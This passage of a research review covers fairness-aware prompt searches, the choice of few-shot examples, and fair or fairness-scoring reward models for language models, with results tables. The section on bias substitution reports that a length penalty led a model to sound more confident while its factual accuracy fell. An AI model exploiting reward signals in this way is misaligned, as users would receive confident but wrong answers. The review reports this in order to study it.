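Conflicts can also make written feedback worse. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, optimised the prompt of a language model that rates summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. Another model compared the ratings with those of human experts and suggested changes to the prompt. Its suggestions scored 9.0 out of 10 for how closely they addressed the given criterion when it handled one criterion at a time, but only 3.7 when it handled all four at once. The model that rewrote the prompt followed the suggestions in both cases, so vague suggestions led to vague prompts. In six of ten set-ups,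 no optimised prompt beat the seed prompt's plain instruction to rate from 1 to 5.

Instructions that work well separately can also interfere with each other when combined. The researchers combined the best instructions they had found for each of four criteria into one prompt. The correlation with human ratings fell to 0.220, down from 0.305 when each criterion had its own prompt and below the seed prompt's 0.284. They suggest that long instructions drew attention away from short ones. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens, while the relevance instruction had about four.

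These findings come from three runs per set-up on one dataset, and a language model scored the suggestions. Stronger models did better. With DeepSeek v4, every version that optimised the four criteria together improved on its seed prompt, and the best scored 0.429, compared with 0.403 for separate prompts. A fairness-aware search may have only two objectives rather than four. Still, the results favour the design of Cherepanova and colleagues, in which the feedback concerns only fairness and the optimiser model cannot change the task instructions.

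### When one bias replaces another

A penalty on one bias can push a search towards another that the reward doesn't measure. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed this when training a model's weights. Reward models often score long answers higher, so the researchers subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

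One explanation is that reward models rely on several imperfect signs of quality, which often occur together. For example, answers that hedge tend to be longer. When length is penalised, dropping the hedges shortens the answer and also makes it sound more confident, which the reward model scores higher.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of existing answers cannot distinguish a real correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers the model gives after optimisation. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed was reported with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

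A prompt search avoids part of this problem because it scores each prompt on the answers that prompt produces. It can still miss any gap the reward leaves out. In this invented example, the four groups are the same size, and the search penalises only the gap between men and women.

| Approval rate | Seed prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 60% | 60% |
| Older men | 50% | 40% |
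| Younger women | 50% | 70% |
| Older women | 40% | 30% |
| Gap by sex | 10 points | 0 points |
| Gap by age | 10 points | 30 points |

The reward indicates complete success, even though older applicants of both sexes are worse off. No experiment has shown a prompt search producing this particular trade-off. The lender's original example involves a similar trade-off between fairness measures, since demographic parity improved while equalised odds got worse.

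The choice of fairness measure matters because measures often disagree. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024), in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, compared measures that test a language model with prompts and found average correlations of only 0.3 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias. A search that improves results on one measure may do little to improve them on the others. Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to track features that a correction doesn't target. For a fairness-aware prompt search, that would mean testing the optimised prompt for gaps on other attributes, on combinations of attributes and under other definitions of fairness.

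### Who has proposed such rewards, and who has tested them

Only a few researchers have included a measure of social bias in a prompt search and tested the result. Cherepanova and colleagues proposed and tested a search for prompts that give equal rates of positive decisions across groups. *Auto-Search and Refinement* (2025) looked for phrases that reduce gender bias when added to a question. It used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and searched for wording that made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A language model then judged the phrases on new questions for bias and quality. This design does not need labels for group membership or correct decisions, but its idea of fairness comes from whoever chose the preferred answers. Marchenko and Somov also tested searches that gave extra weight to the worst-off identities in online comments.

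Li and colleagues suggest adding fairness to their bandit method but leave it to future work. More work has gone into rewards used to update a model's weights. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train reward models under fairness constraints. *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model with a reward for fairness, neutrality and good language. Du and colleagues measured racial and gender bias in the classifiers they trained. These studies show that a reward can include a measure of social bias, but not how well such a reward works when only the prompt can change.

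## Do fairness-aware prompt searches reduce bias without losing accuracy?

The available evidence suggests that fairness-aware searches can often reduce bias without losing accuracy, at least compared with the seed prompt. Cherepanova and colleagues ran such searches on 12 combinations of model and dataset. Women and men received positive decisions at more similar rates in all 12. Accuracy rose in six combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in five, by at most five percentage points. But these results cover only one protected attribute, on small models that are now out of date, and some of the accuracy gains may not reflect better judgement.

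### Searching for a fairer sentence

The figures below come from the version of the study in the 2025 proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The study uses four datasets, which are Adult, the German credit records, and two from a 2018 US census survey of New York State, ACS Income and ACS Coverage. In ACS Income, the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and in ACS Coverage, whether someone has public health insurance.

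The seed prompt described the task and gave some advice on it but didn't mention fairness. The search described earlier added one sentence about fairness and rewrote it over 100 rounds. The researchers then took the Pareto-optimal sentences with a parity ratio of at least 0.9 and chose the one with the highest accuracy on 50 labelled validation examples.

Each cell shows the result with the seed prompt and then with the chosen sentence. Equalised odds is a ratio, so 1 means the error rates are the same for women and men.

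| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalised-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Llama 3 8B | 77% → 77% | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.79 |
| Adult | Mistral 7B | 83% → 81% | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.43 → 0.77 |
| Adult | Mixtral 8x7B | 79% → 78% | 0.51 → 0.95 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| German credit | Llama 3 8B | 56% → 57% | 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.66 → 0.81 |
| German credit | Mistral 7B | 62% → 70% | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
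| German credit | Mixtral 8x7B | 47% → 58% | 0.72 → 0.94 | 0.65 → 0.83 |
| ACS Coverage | Llama 3 8B | 62% → 67% | 0.73 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.93 |
| ACS Coverage | Mistral 7B | 67% → 66% | 0.49 → 0.94 | 0.26 → 0.88 |
| ACS Coverage | Mixtral 8x7B | 65% → 64% | 0.83 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.90 |
| ACS Income | Llama 3 8B | 71% → 74% | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.82 |
| ACS Income | Mistral 7B | 76% → 71% | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
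| ACS Income | Mixtral 8x7B | 71% → 72% | 0.85 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.89 |

On average, the parity ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.91. The "80% rule" treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of unequal impact. Six of the 12 combinations began below that level, and only one ended below it. Some of the largest gains came with almost no loss of accuracy. For Mixtral on Adult, the ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.95 while accuracy fell by one point.

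The exception was Mistral on Adult, which reached a ratio of only 0.55. Presumably none of the sentences from its search met the target of 0.9. A different method raised Mistral's ratio on the same data to 0.93, so the model could treat the sexes more equally. The weakness may lie in the optimiser, since a model with seven billion parameters was writing its own instructions. The researchers say success depends on the model's "creativity", but they did not try a stronger model as the optimiser.

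#### Where the accuracy gains came from

Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on average, but that gain came entirely from the German credit data. Gains and losses on the other three datasets almost exactly cancel out. About 70% of the applicants in the full German dataset have good credit, so a model that approved everyone would be about 70% accurate and have a parity ratio of 1. All three models started well below 70% accuracy. A prompt sentence that only made them more lenient could therefore have improved both accuracy and the parity ratio without helping them tell good applicants from bad ones. The published results don't include approval rates, so we can't check this.

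The Adult results need a similar comparison. About three-quarters of the people in that dataset earned $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would be about 76% accurate. Llama's accuracy stayed at 77% under the fairer prompt, only about one percentage point above that baseline.

Llama's result on ACS Coverage is better evidence that fairness and accuracy can improve together. The model's accuracy rose from 62% to 67%, and both fairness ratios rose above 0.9. This is consistent with the model having made avoidable mistakes about one sex. Smaller changes in accuracy are weaker evidence, because an accuracy of about 77% measured on 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

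#### Fairer by one measure, less fair by another

The search rewarded only equal rates of positive decisions (parity), and equalised odds got worse in four of the 12 combinations. For Llama on Adult, the parity ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.94, but the equalised-odds ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.79. On ACS Income, the same model's parity ratio rose slightly, while its equalised-odds ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.82.

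The measures conflict here as they do in the lender's example. On ACS Coverage, however, both ratios improved for every model, with Mistral's equalised-odds ratio rising from 0.26 to 0.88.

An instruction to approve both sexes equally often can't work as a quota, because the task model judges one person at a time and has no record of how many women or men it has already approved. The instruction can only make the model more likely to approve one sex or less likely to approve the other. The strength of this effect is hard to predict from the wording, so it makes sense to test many versions. The researchers found the instructions easy to read but often couldn't tell why some worked better than others.

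### Would a simpler method do as well?

As an alternative to searching for a prompt, Cherepanova and colleagues tried three hand-written fairness instructions on Adult: ignore sex completely, give positive answers to women and men at the same rate, and give them to women slightly more often. Some improved parity in some of the four models tested, but none worked consistently in all four. They published the results as a chart without exact figures, so it is hard to say how much the search improved on the best hand-written instruction for each model.

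Newer models also respond unevenly to fairness instructions. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested an added fairness instruction on questions about salaries and prices in India. The instruction reduced bias in most of the models, but in English it made almost no difference to DeepSeek V3.2 and clearly increased bias in GLM 5.1.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that, in hiring decisions, simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details. These results support searching for an instruction that suits the model and task. However, the search produces an instruction of the same general kind, which might also fail when a developer adds more context.

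#### Training a soft prompt

Soft prompts trained with a fairness penalty were about as fair as the searched sentences but usually less accurate. The researchers started the training from 50 tokens of the task instructions and used data on 1,000 people, with the model's original answers as labels. Accuracy fell in six of the eight combinations they tested, and by two points on average across all eight. The searched sentences gained about one point on the same eight.

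The largest accuracy loss was for Mistral on ACS Coverage, from 67% to 56% with the soft prompt, which gave a parity ratio of 0.92. With the searched sentence, the model's accuracy was 66% and its ratio was 0.94. The researchers suggest that soft-prompt training may be sensitive to its settings or held back by the unreliable labels.

#### Changing the worked examples

Worked examples in the prompt gave the most consistent gains in parity. For each person, the researchers added similar people of the same sex to the prompt as examples, labelled with the model's original answers. They varied the share of examples with a positive answer, using six levels for women and six for men, for a total of 36 combinations.

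The best combination reached a parity ratio of at least 0.90 for every model and dataset. For Mistral on Adult, where the searched sentence had failed, the ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.93 and accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. Average accuracy across the 12 combinations fell by less than half a point. But on ACS Income, the method reduced the equalised-odds ratio for all three models, and Mistral's fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

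The choice of examples clearly affected decisions. When prompts for women on the Adult dataset contained more positive examples, Llama gave women more positive answers, until their rate of positive answers exceeded men's. Randomly chosen examples did not reliably have this effect.

This control requires longer prompts, which cost more to run. The system also has to know each person's sex and prepare different examples for women and men, whereas a sentence found by search gives everyone the same prompt. A lender may not be allowed to use applicants' sex in this way, even to make its approval rates more equal.

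For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional model, CatBoost, on 50 labelled people with a fairness constraint. The sentences found by the search led to higher parity than CatBoost in 11 of 12 combinations, and higher accuracy in seven. This comparison applies only when labels are scarce, since conventional models usually improve with more data.

#### How far the results go

All three models in the search date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may start with smaller gaps or follow a fairness instruction more reliably. The researchers measured fairness only between women and men. The ACS records include race, but the researchers don't report whether the chosen sentences widened racial gaps. They warn that improving fairness for one attribute could make other biases worse.

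They also chose prompts using only 50 validation examples. With a sample that small, an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about six percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences they based the choice on. They measured parity on the same test set they used to pick the winning prompts, so the reported ratios are probably too favourable. Other fairness-aware searches can have this problem too, and Marchenko and Somov examine how much of a reported gain is real.

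### Earlier work on choosing examples

Fairness-guided selection of examples began with a different meaning of fairness. In 2023, Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models*, proposed choosing examples that don't push a model towards any particular answer. They placed the examples before an input with no content, such as "[N/A]", and scored the model's response with

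$$\text{fair}(\rho) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid \rho \oplus \eta)\,\log p(y \mid \rho \oplus \eta)$$

where ρ is the set of examples, η the empty input and y a possible label. The score is the entropy of the model's answer, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the labels. If the model gives "positive" and "negative" a probability of 50% each, the score is 0.69. If it gives them 90% and 10%, the score is 0.33.

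Even eight examples can be chosen and ordered in 109,600 ways, so Ma and colleagues used a greedy search that adds one example at a time, choosing the one that gives the highest fairness score. The search needs no separate set of labelled test cases. They found that prompts with higher fairness scores were usually more accurate, and reported relative improvements of more than 10% over earlier methods. Like ZEPO's, their fairness score measures balance between labels, not between social groups.

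Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, tested how the examples in a prompt affect fairness across social groups. They compared prompts with no examples to prompts with ten examples, chosen in five different ways, on 12 models and three tasks: predicting occupations, judging the mood of tweets and detecting offensive posts. Adding randomly chosen examples improved performance about 70% of the time but made the models less fair about 60% of the time.

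Two models on the offensive-post task show how much the result can vary. Performance is the F1 score, which combines how many offensive or harmless posts the model finds with how often its labels are correct. The gap is the largest difference between racial groups in the share of posts the model correctly identifies.

| Model | Prompt | F1 score | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-003 | No examples | 64.1 | 15.3 |
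| davinci-003 | Random examples | 70.0 | 26.0 |
| davinci-003 | Examples balanced by race | 69.0 | 20.5 |
| Flan-UL2 | No examples | 60.9 | 29.0 |
| Flan-UL2 | Random examples | 68.4 | 16.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | Examples balanced by race | 69.1 | 17.4 |

For davinci-003, random examples gave the highest F1 score of the six options. A search for performance alone would have chosen them and widened the gap from 15.3 to 26.0 points. For Flan-UL2, the same search would have chosen the balanced examples and narrowed the gap considerably. So the same change to a prompt can amplify bias in one model and reduce it in another.

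Balancing the examples by race did not stop the gap from growing for davinci-003. Choosing examples from the same group as the person or text in question helped little and was among the least successful strategies overall. In a later study, Cherepanova and colleagues also matched the examples to each person's sex, but they deliberately changed how many of the examples had positive answers, which may be why their method moved the rates much more reliably.

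Some of the fairest results that Aguirre and colleagues recorded came from models that performed worse than random guessing. These models treated the groups alike mainly because they performed poorly for all of them, so the researchers excluded those results when judging fairness.

### Searching for phrases against gender stereotypes

FaIRMaker, the system in *Auto-Search and Refinement*, aims to remove gender stereotypes from written answers rather than equalise decisions. Its dataset has about 8,000 questions on gender, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers built FaIRMaker in three stages.

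1. **Search.** They placed 20 random tokens with a question and changed the tokens to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.
2. **Filtering.** A language model compared answers with and without each resulting phrase on new questions. The researchers kept the phrases that led to better answers.
3. **Rewriting.** ChatGPT examined each question, the two answers and the phrase, then wrote a short instruction in plain English. The researchers trained a smaller model on about 18,000 of these cases so that it could write such instructions itself.

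The first stage minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log f(y_c \mid s \oplus x) + \alpha \log f(y_r \mid s \oplus x)$$

where s is the phrase, x the question, f the probability the model gives to an answer, and α the weight on avoiding the rejected answer $y_r$ relative to producing the preferred answer $y_c$. The search technique comes from work on attacking language models. It uses the model's gradients, which estimate how small changes affect the loss, to shortlist 256 replacements for each of the 20 tokens. It then tests 512 of these 5,120 changes and keeps the best. A search of 300 steps took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

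Computing gradients requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers searched on an open model, Llama2-Alpaca, which they chose because it was biased. The resulting phrases are mostly nonsense, full of broken words and stray brackets, and on their own they had almost no effect on the Qwen models or GPT-3.5. The rewriting stage is largely meant to solve this problem.

When a user asks a question, FaIRMaker picks a stored phrase at random, and the smaller model turns it into an instruction that suits the question. This usually takes about 1.5 seconds. Each question gets its own instruction, so a developer can't read and approve a single optimised prompt in advance.

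#### What it changed

The table shows bias on the gender questions in BBQ, where lower is better, and the average quality of answers on three sets of general tasks. GPT-4 scored the quality from 0 to 5.

| Model | Bias, clear questions | Bias, ambiguous questions | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Alpaca | 1.07 → 0.52 | 0.80 → 0.38 | 2.70 → 3.28 |
| Llama2-Chat | 2.23 → 0.65 | 1.67 → 0.46 | 3.88 → 4.14 |
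| Qwen2 | 4.64 → 2.93 | 1.38 → 0.55 | 4.55 → 4.57 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.21 → 0.69 | 0.03 → 0.01 | 4.61 → 4.59 |

Bias fell by 37% to 71% on clear questions and by 53% to 72% on ambiguous ones. Several bias scores are above 1, the highest value on BBQ's original scale, so the researchers presumably multiplied them by 100. If so, the models had little measurable gender bias to begin with, and the large percentages describe small absolute changes. The study doesn't report accuracy on BBQ, so it is unclear whether the models gave more correct answers or chose "unknown" more often.

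Hand-written prompts did worse. One asked the model to treat people equally and to choose "unknown" when it lacked information. This prompt reduced bias in all four models on ambiguous questions, but on clear questions it increased the bias score of both Qwen models, from 4.64 to 5.04 for Qwen2 and from 1.21 to 1.75 for Qwen2.5.

Another hand-written prompt was meant to counter a stereotype with a sentence about a man called Austin who became a dental hygienist, but it could also lead the model to include irrelevant material in its answers. In one case, when asked what a credit card was, the model went on to discuss Austin's career.

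FaIRMaker barely affected general quality in the stronger models. The largest drop on any of the three sets of tasks was 0.05 points, for Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5. But these scores are a language model's ratings of the answers, not a measure of accuracy. Also, half of the cases used to train FaIRMaker's instruction writer came from general tasks and taught it to improve ordinary answers. Those improvements could hide a loss of quality caused by reducing bias, especially in the weaker models.

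It is also unclear how much the search itself contributes. On a separate set of gender questions, GPT-4 preferred Llama2-Alpaca's answers with FaIRMaker to its original answers 56% of the time. Without the rewriting step, this fell to 43%. The study did not test the instruction writer without a phrase to work from, so most of the benefit might come from ChatGPT's advice rather than the day-long search.

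When the researchers trained Llama2-Alpaca's weights on the same preferred and rejected answers, the model did better than FaIRMaker on questions similar to the training ones, but it did worse on BBQ and performed worse on general tasks than before. Adding FaIRMaker to the trained model reduced bias further and removed the loss on general tasks.

### Searching prompts for models that read images

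*Distilling the Essence, Discarding the Dross* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied prompt search to multimodal models, which can take images as well as text. Their method, Historical Reflection-Guided Prompt Optimization, looks for an instruction that stops a model from giving stereotyped answers on a particular task. It doesn't need access to the model's internals.

The search tries an instruction, checks its effect and adds it to either a history of successes or a history of failures. The model then compares the two histories to work out what makes an instruction effective, and writes the next one accordingly. The aim is to keep good wording and avoid repeating bad ideas. In the search by Cherepanova and colleagues, by contrast, the optimiser saw only the fairest earlier sentence and two random ones, so it could easily repeat a failed idea.

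Hu and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with eight open models and two commercial ones. The tests covered ten types of bias and two combinations of types, a much wider range than sex alone. The researchers report that the method strongly reduces bias, generalises well and produces prompts that people can interpret.

This suggests that fairness-aware search is useful beyond text and gender. But, as with BBQ, fewer stereotyped answers don't necessarily mean fairer decisions.

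### What does fairness cost in accuracy?

Most of these comparisons measure accuracy against the seed prompt. A developer who plans to optimise a prompt anyway also needs to know how accurate it would be after a search for accuracy alone. Suppose the lender's seed prompt is 77% accurate, a fairness-aware search keeps it at 77%, and a search for accuracy alone would have raised it to 83%. The fairer prompt is then six percentage points less accurate than the one the developer would otherwise have used, even though it matches the seed prompt. Neither Cherepanova and colleagues nor *Auto-Search and Refinement* made this comparison, so it is unknown how much accuracy a developer gives up by choosing a fairness-aware search.

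The table lists the methods tested on text. The first eight rows show averages across the four datasets in the study by Cherepanova and colleagues. The studies use different fairness measures, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable between them.

| Method | Model | Change in fairness | Change in accuracy or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched sentence | Llama 3 8B | Parity ratio 0.80 → 0.94 | Accuracy 66.5% → 68.8% |
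| Searched sentence | Mistral 7B | Parity ratio 0.63 → 0.83 | Accuracy 72.0% → 72.0% |
| Searched sentence | Mixtral 8x7B | Parity ratio 0.73 → 0.95 | Accuracy 65.5% → 68.0% |
| Selected examples | Llama 3 8B | Parity ratio 0.80 → 0.93 | Accuracy 66.5% → 68.3% |
| Selected examples | Mistral 7B | Parity ratio 0.63 → 0.95 | Accuracy 72.0% → 69.8% |
| Selected examples | Mixtral 8x7B | Parity ratio 0.73 → 0.94 | Accuracy 65.5% → 64.8% |
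| Soft prompt | Llama 3 8B | Parity ratio 0.80 → 0.94 | Accuracy 66.5% → 66.8% |
| Soft prompt | Mistral 7B | Parity ratio 0.63 → 0.91 | Accuracy 72.0% → 67.8% |
| Examples balanced by race (Aguirre and colleagues) | davinci-003 | Gap 15.3 → 20.5 points | F1 score 64.1 → 69.0 |
| Examples balanced by race (Aguirre and colleagues) | Flan-UL2 | Gap 29.0 → 17.4 points | F1 score 60.9 → 69.1 |
| FaIRMaker | Four open models | BBQ bias down 37% to 72% | General quality −0.02 to +0.58 on a scale of 0 to 5 |

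## Can reward models be made fair, or trained to score fairness?

The searches in the previous section measured fairness by counting decisions or by comparing preferred and rejected answers. Developers can also build fairness into the scorer by training a reward model that scores quality equally reliably for every group, or one that scores fairness. A lender would need the first kind to make its refusal letters clearer, and the second to catch prejudice in its language model's reasoning.

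Researchers have built both fair reward models and reward models that score fairness. In their tests, bias usually fell with little measured loss of quality. They used these reward models to train a language model's weights or to choose among its answers, but no published experiment appears to have used one as the scorer in a prompt search.

### Scoring quality equally well for every group

From people's choices between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to estimate the probability that a person preferred answer w to answer l:

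$$p = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where x is the question, r the reward, and σ a function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary training raises this probability for the answers people chose, on average over all pairs. The average can hide poor predictions for a small group.

Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), the method of Choi and colleagues, adds a limit on the differences between groups:

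$$\min_{r}\ L(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i,j}\,|q_i - q_j| \le \tau$$

where L is the ordinary training loss, qᵢ the average of p over group i's pairs, and τ the limit. Suppose the reward model gives an average probability of 70% to the answers that younger people preferred and 62% to those that older people preferred. With a limit of two percentage points, training has to close most of the gap. It does so through a penalty that grows while the gap is over the limit. The method compares each group with a single reference group, so nine groups need eight comparisons instead of 36.

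Developers can choose among three versions of q. Demographic parity averages over all of a group's pairs. Equalised odds takes separate averages for the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly. The third version, which the researchers call counterfactual fairness, compares groups only among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age in an education service. Counterfactual fairness usually means something stricter, that the result would stay the same if the person belonged to another group.

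All three versions equalise how well the reward model predicts each group's preferences, which resembles closing the agreement gap that Li, Fang and colleagues measured in nine reward models. This doesn't guarantee that the model treats each group's writing equally. A reward model could predict the preferences of Black and White raters equally well and still give lower scores to text in African American Language.

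#### What the proofs cover

Choi and colleagues derive a bound on the gap that remains in the reward model on new data. The bound tightens with longer training and with more data from the smallest group. But the proof assumes convexity, which neural networks generally lack, so the bound is a useful guide but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

Their main theorem concerns what happens when the reward trains a language model. Take one starting model and train it twice, once with the fair reward and once with an ordinary one. According to the theorem,

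$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{fair}}) \le \Delta(\pi_{\text{ordinary}}) + \varepsilon$$

where Δ is the gap between groups in the trained model and ε a small error term. The theorem promises a model that is at least about as fair, which need not mean a fairer one.

The proof assumes that a smaller gap in the reward always produces a smaller gap in the trained model. This can fail if the starting model is biased. Suppose it gives the preferred answer to 70% of men and 50% of women. An ordinary reward that happens to favour women could bring both groups to 70%. A fair reward that raises the odds of the preferred answer by half for everyone would produce 78% for men and 60% for women. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption about the starting model.

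A third result limits how much training can widen the starting model's gap:

$$\Delta(\pi) \le \Delta(\pi_{\text{start}}) + \sqrt{2D}$$

where D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The limit is loose. With D at 0.02, the gap could still grow by 20 percentage points, and with D above 0.5 the formula rules out nothing.

#### What changed in the tests

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences between answers that also records their backgrounds. They then had each reward model choose answers to BBQ's multiple-choice questions. The table compares the original language models with the version of FARO that uses demographic parity. A bias score closer to zero is better.

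| Model | Accuracy, clear questions | Accuracy, ambiguous questions | Bias, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 83.2% → 83.9% | 63.9% → 63.2% | 14.7 → 6.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 71.9% → 72.0% | 42.1% → 46.6% | 11.9 → 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 74.1% → 75.1% | 59.0% → 59.2% | 11.4 → 9.1 |

Bias on ambiguous questions fell in all nine combinations of model and fairness criterion, by 5% to 54%. Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points on either kind of question.

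These comparisons leave out an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data rather than the fairness limit. The BBQ test measured the reward model's own choices, so it doesn't show whether a language model trained with the reward becomes fairer.

A test on US census data about employment included an unconstrained model for comparison. With the fairness constraint, the parity gap fell from 3.7 to 0.7 percentage points and accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%. The change in accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs, so the constraint did not detectably reduce accuracy.

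*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward fairness" in another sense, treating rewards as a resource to share evenly among types of data, such as long and short answers or questions about helpfulness and harm. The paper focuses on length and category, with only a simple check on social bias. In that check, an ordinary reward model tended to score the more stereotypical of two sentences higher, and the paper's versions reduced the difference.

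### Scoring the fairness of reasoning

Hall and colleagues built a Fairness Reward Model that scores each step of a model's written reasoning for fairness. They first had four Llama models write many chains of reasoning for each of 4,395 BBQ questions. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every step as biased or unbiased, marking 53,500 of about 255,000 steps as biased. Hall and colleagues trained a small model, with one billion parameters, to predict these labels.

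To make a decision, a language model writes 32 chains of reasoning about the same case, each ending in an answer. The score of a chain, r, is the average of its step scores. The chains then vote, with weights

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(r_k/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(r_j/T)}$$

where T, the temperature, sets how much fairness counts. In the earlier example of the 21-year-old defendant, the chain that treated his race as neutral scored 0.931, and the one that counted it against him scored 0.699. At a temperature of 0.2, which the researchers used in most tests, the fairer chain has about 3.2 times the weight of the other, so four chains as biased as the second would still outvote it. At 0.01, its weight is about 12 billion times as large, and the fairest chain effectively decides alone.

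Hall and colleagues tested the method on three tasks without retraining it:

- **Reoffending (COMPAS).** The difference in false positive rates between Black and White defendants fell by 25% to 75%, with no significant loss of accuracy.
- **Comment moderation.** Gaps by religion and sexual orientation shrank by up to 40%. For religion, the equalised-odds gap, here the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, started above 60 percentage points and fell by more than ten.
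- **Occupations.** On Bias in Bios, where a model guesses people's jobs from short biographies, the gap between women and men narrowed by more than 20%.

An instruction to reason fairly did worse. It reduced the gaps in some cases but substantially lowered accuracy.

The method also worked, though less evenly, on reasoning from Mistral, which had supplied none of the training data. On COMPAS, accuracy rose by more than 10% and the equalised-odds gap shrank, but the gap in true positive rates alone was wider than under a simple majority vote.

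The labels are the weakest part. When three of the researchers labelled samples of about 100 steps, they agreed with one another 88% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini 75% of the time. Most steps are unbiased, so agreement can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 between people and only 0.23 between people and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini sometimes marked a step as biased just because it named a group, and it missed stereotypes that the reasoning implied or presented as invented facts.

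*BiasFilter* (2025) applies a fairness reward while the model is generating text. The model produces several versions of the next passage, the method drops those with low fairness scores, and the model continues from the rest. Like the weighted vote, this changes which output the user receives without changing the prompt or the model's weights.

### Fairness rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. An early fairness reward of this kind comes from Cao, Cheng and Wang (2024), in *AGR*. They had a model answer versions of a question about young, middle-aged and old people, and defined the reward as

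$$R = \sum_{a} Q_a - \lambda \sum_{a \neq b} |Q_a - Q_b|$$

where Q is the quality of the answer for an age group. This is the weighted sum of performance and fairness again, with quality in place of accuracy.

Adding the penalty to the training narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served age groups in all eight combinations of model and test. For Qwen1.5-7B, the gap fell from 4.7 to 2.5 percentage points on one test. Accuracy rose for every age group, but all the tests were about age bias, so they could not show whether the models lost ability elsewhere.

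#### When an ordinary reward widens the gap

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested training without a fairness reward. They wrote 2,582 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they mentioned a Black or a White person, or a woman or a man. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the difference should not affect the answer. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on these pairs, using an existing reward model called Skywork that scores only quality. The answers' Skywork scores rose, but the model treated the groups less equally than before, both in yes-or-no decisions and in free text.

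The reward model, Skywork, was part of the cause. It scored the same answer higher in 69% of comparisons when the request mentioned a White person instead of a Black person, and in 74% when the request mentioned a man instead of a woman. Such a preference, if constant, does not affect the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), because GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same request.

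But Skywork also gave a small bonus to answers written for the group named in the request. This bonus affects GRPO because it rewards the model for tailoring its answers to race or gender. A prompt search with the same scorer would plausibly have the same weakness. The constant preference would cancel out if the search tested every prompt on the same requests, but an instruction to tailor answers to the user's gender could still raise the score.

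The most successful remedy scores both answers in a pair as replies to the same request. Suppose a woman and a man ask the model the same question. The software changes "he" to "she" and similar words in the answer to the man, then scores both answers as replies to the woman. It does the same in the other direction. Any difference in score now comes from the answers themselves, and training penalises the difference in average scores.

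This remedy and three others slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. On new requests, all four reached about the same quality score as ordinary training. When Demir and colleagues doubled the weight of the penalty, the gap in yes-or-no decisions shrank further, but Skywork's score fell, and three other language models rated the answers lower for equal treatment. Skywork supplied both the training reward and the main measure of quality, so these results would not show a loss that Skywork cannot detect.

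#### Costs that the tests could miss

*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to maximise a reward for fairness alone. The reward model learned from the judgements of three commercial language models, which picked the most and least biased of four sentences. The table shows Phi-2's results before and after training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
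| Toxicity of text about social groups (BOLD; lower is better) | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions | 27.5% | 31.2% |
| Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 38.4% | 39.4% |

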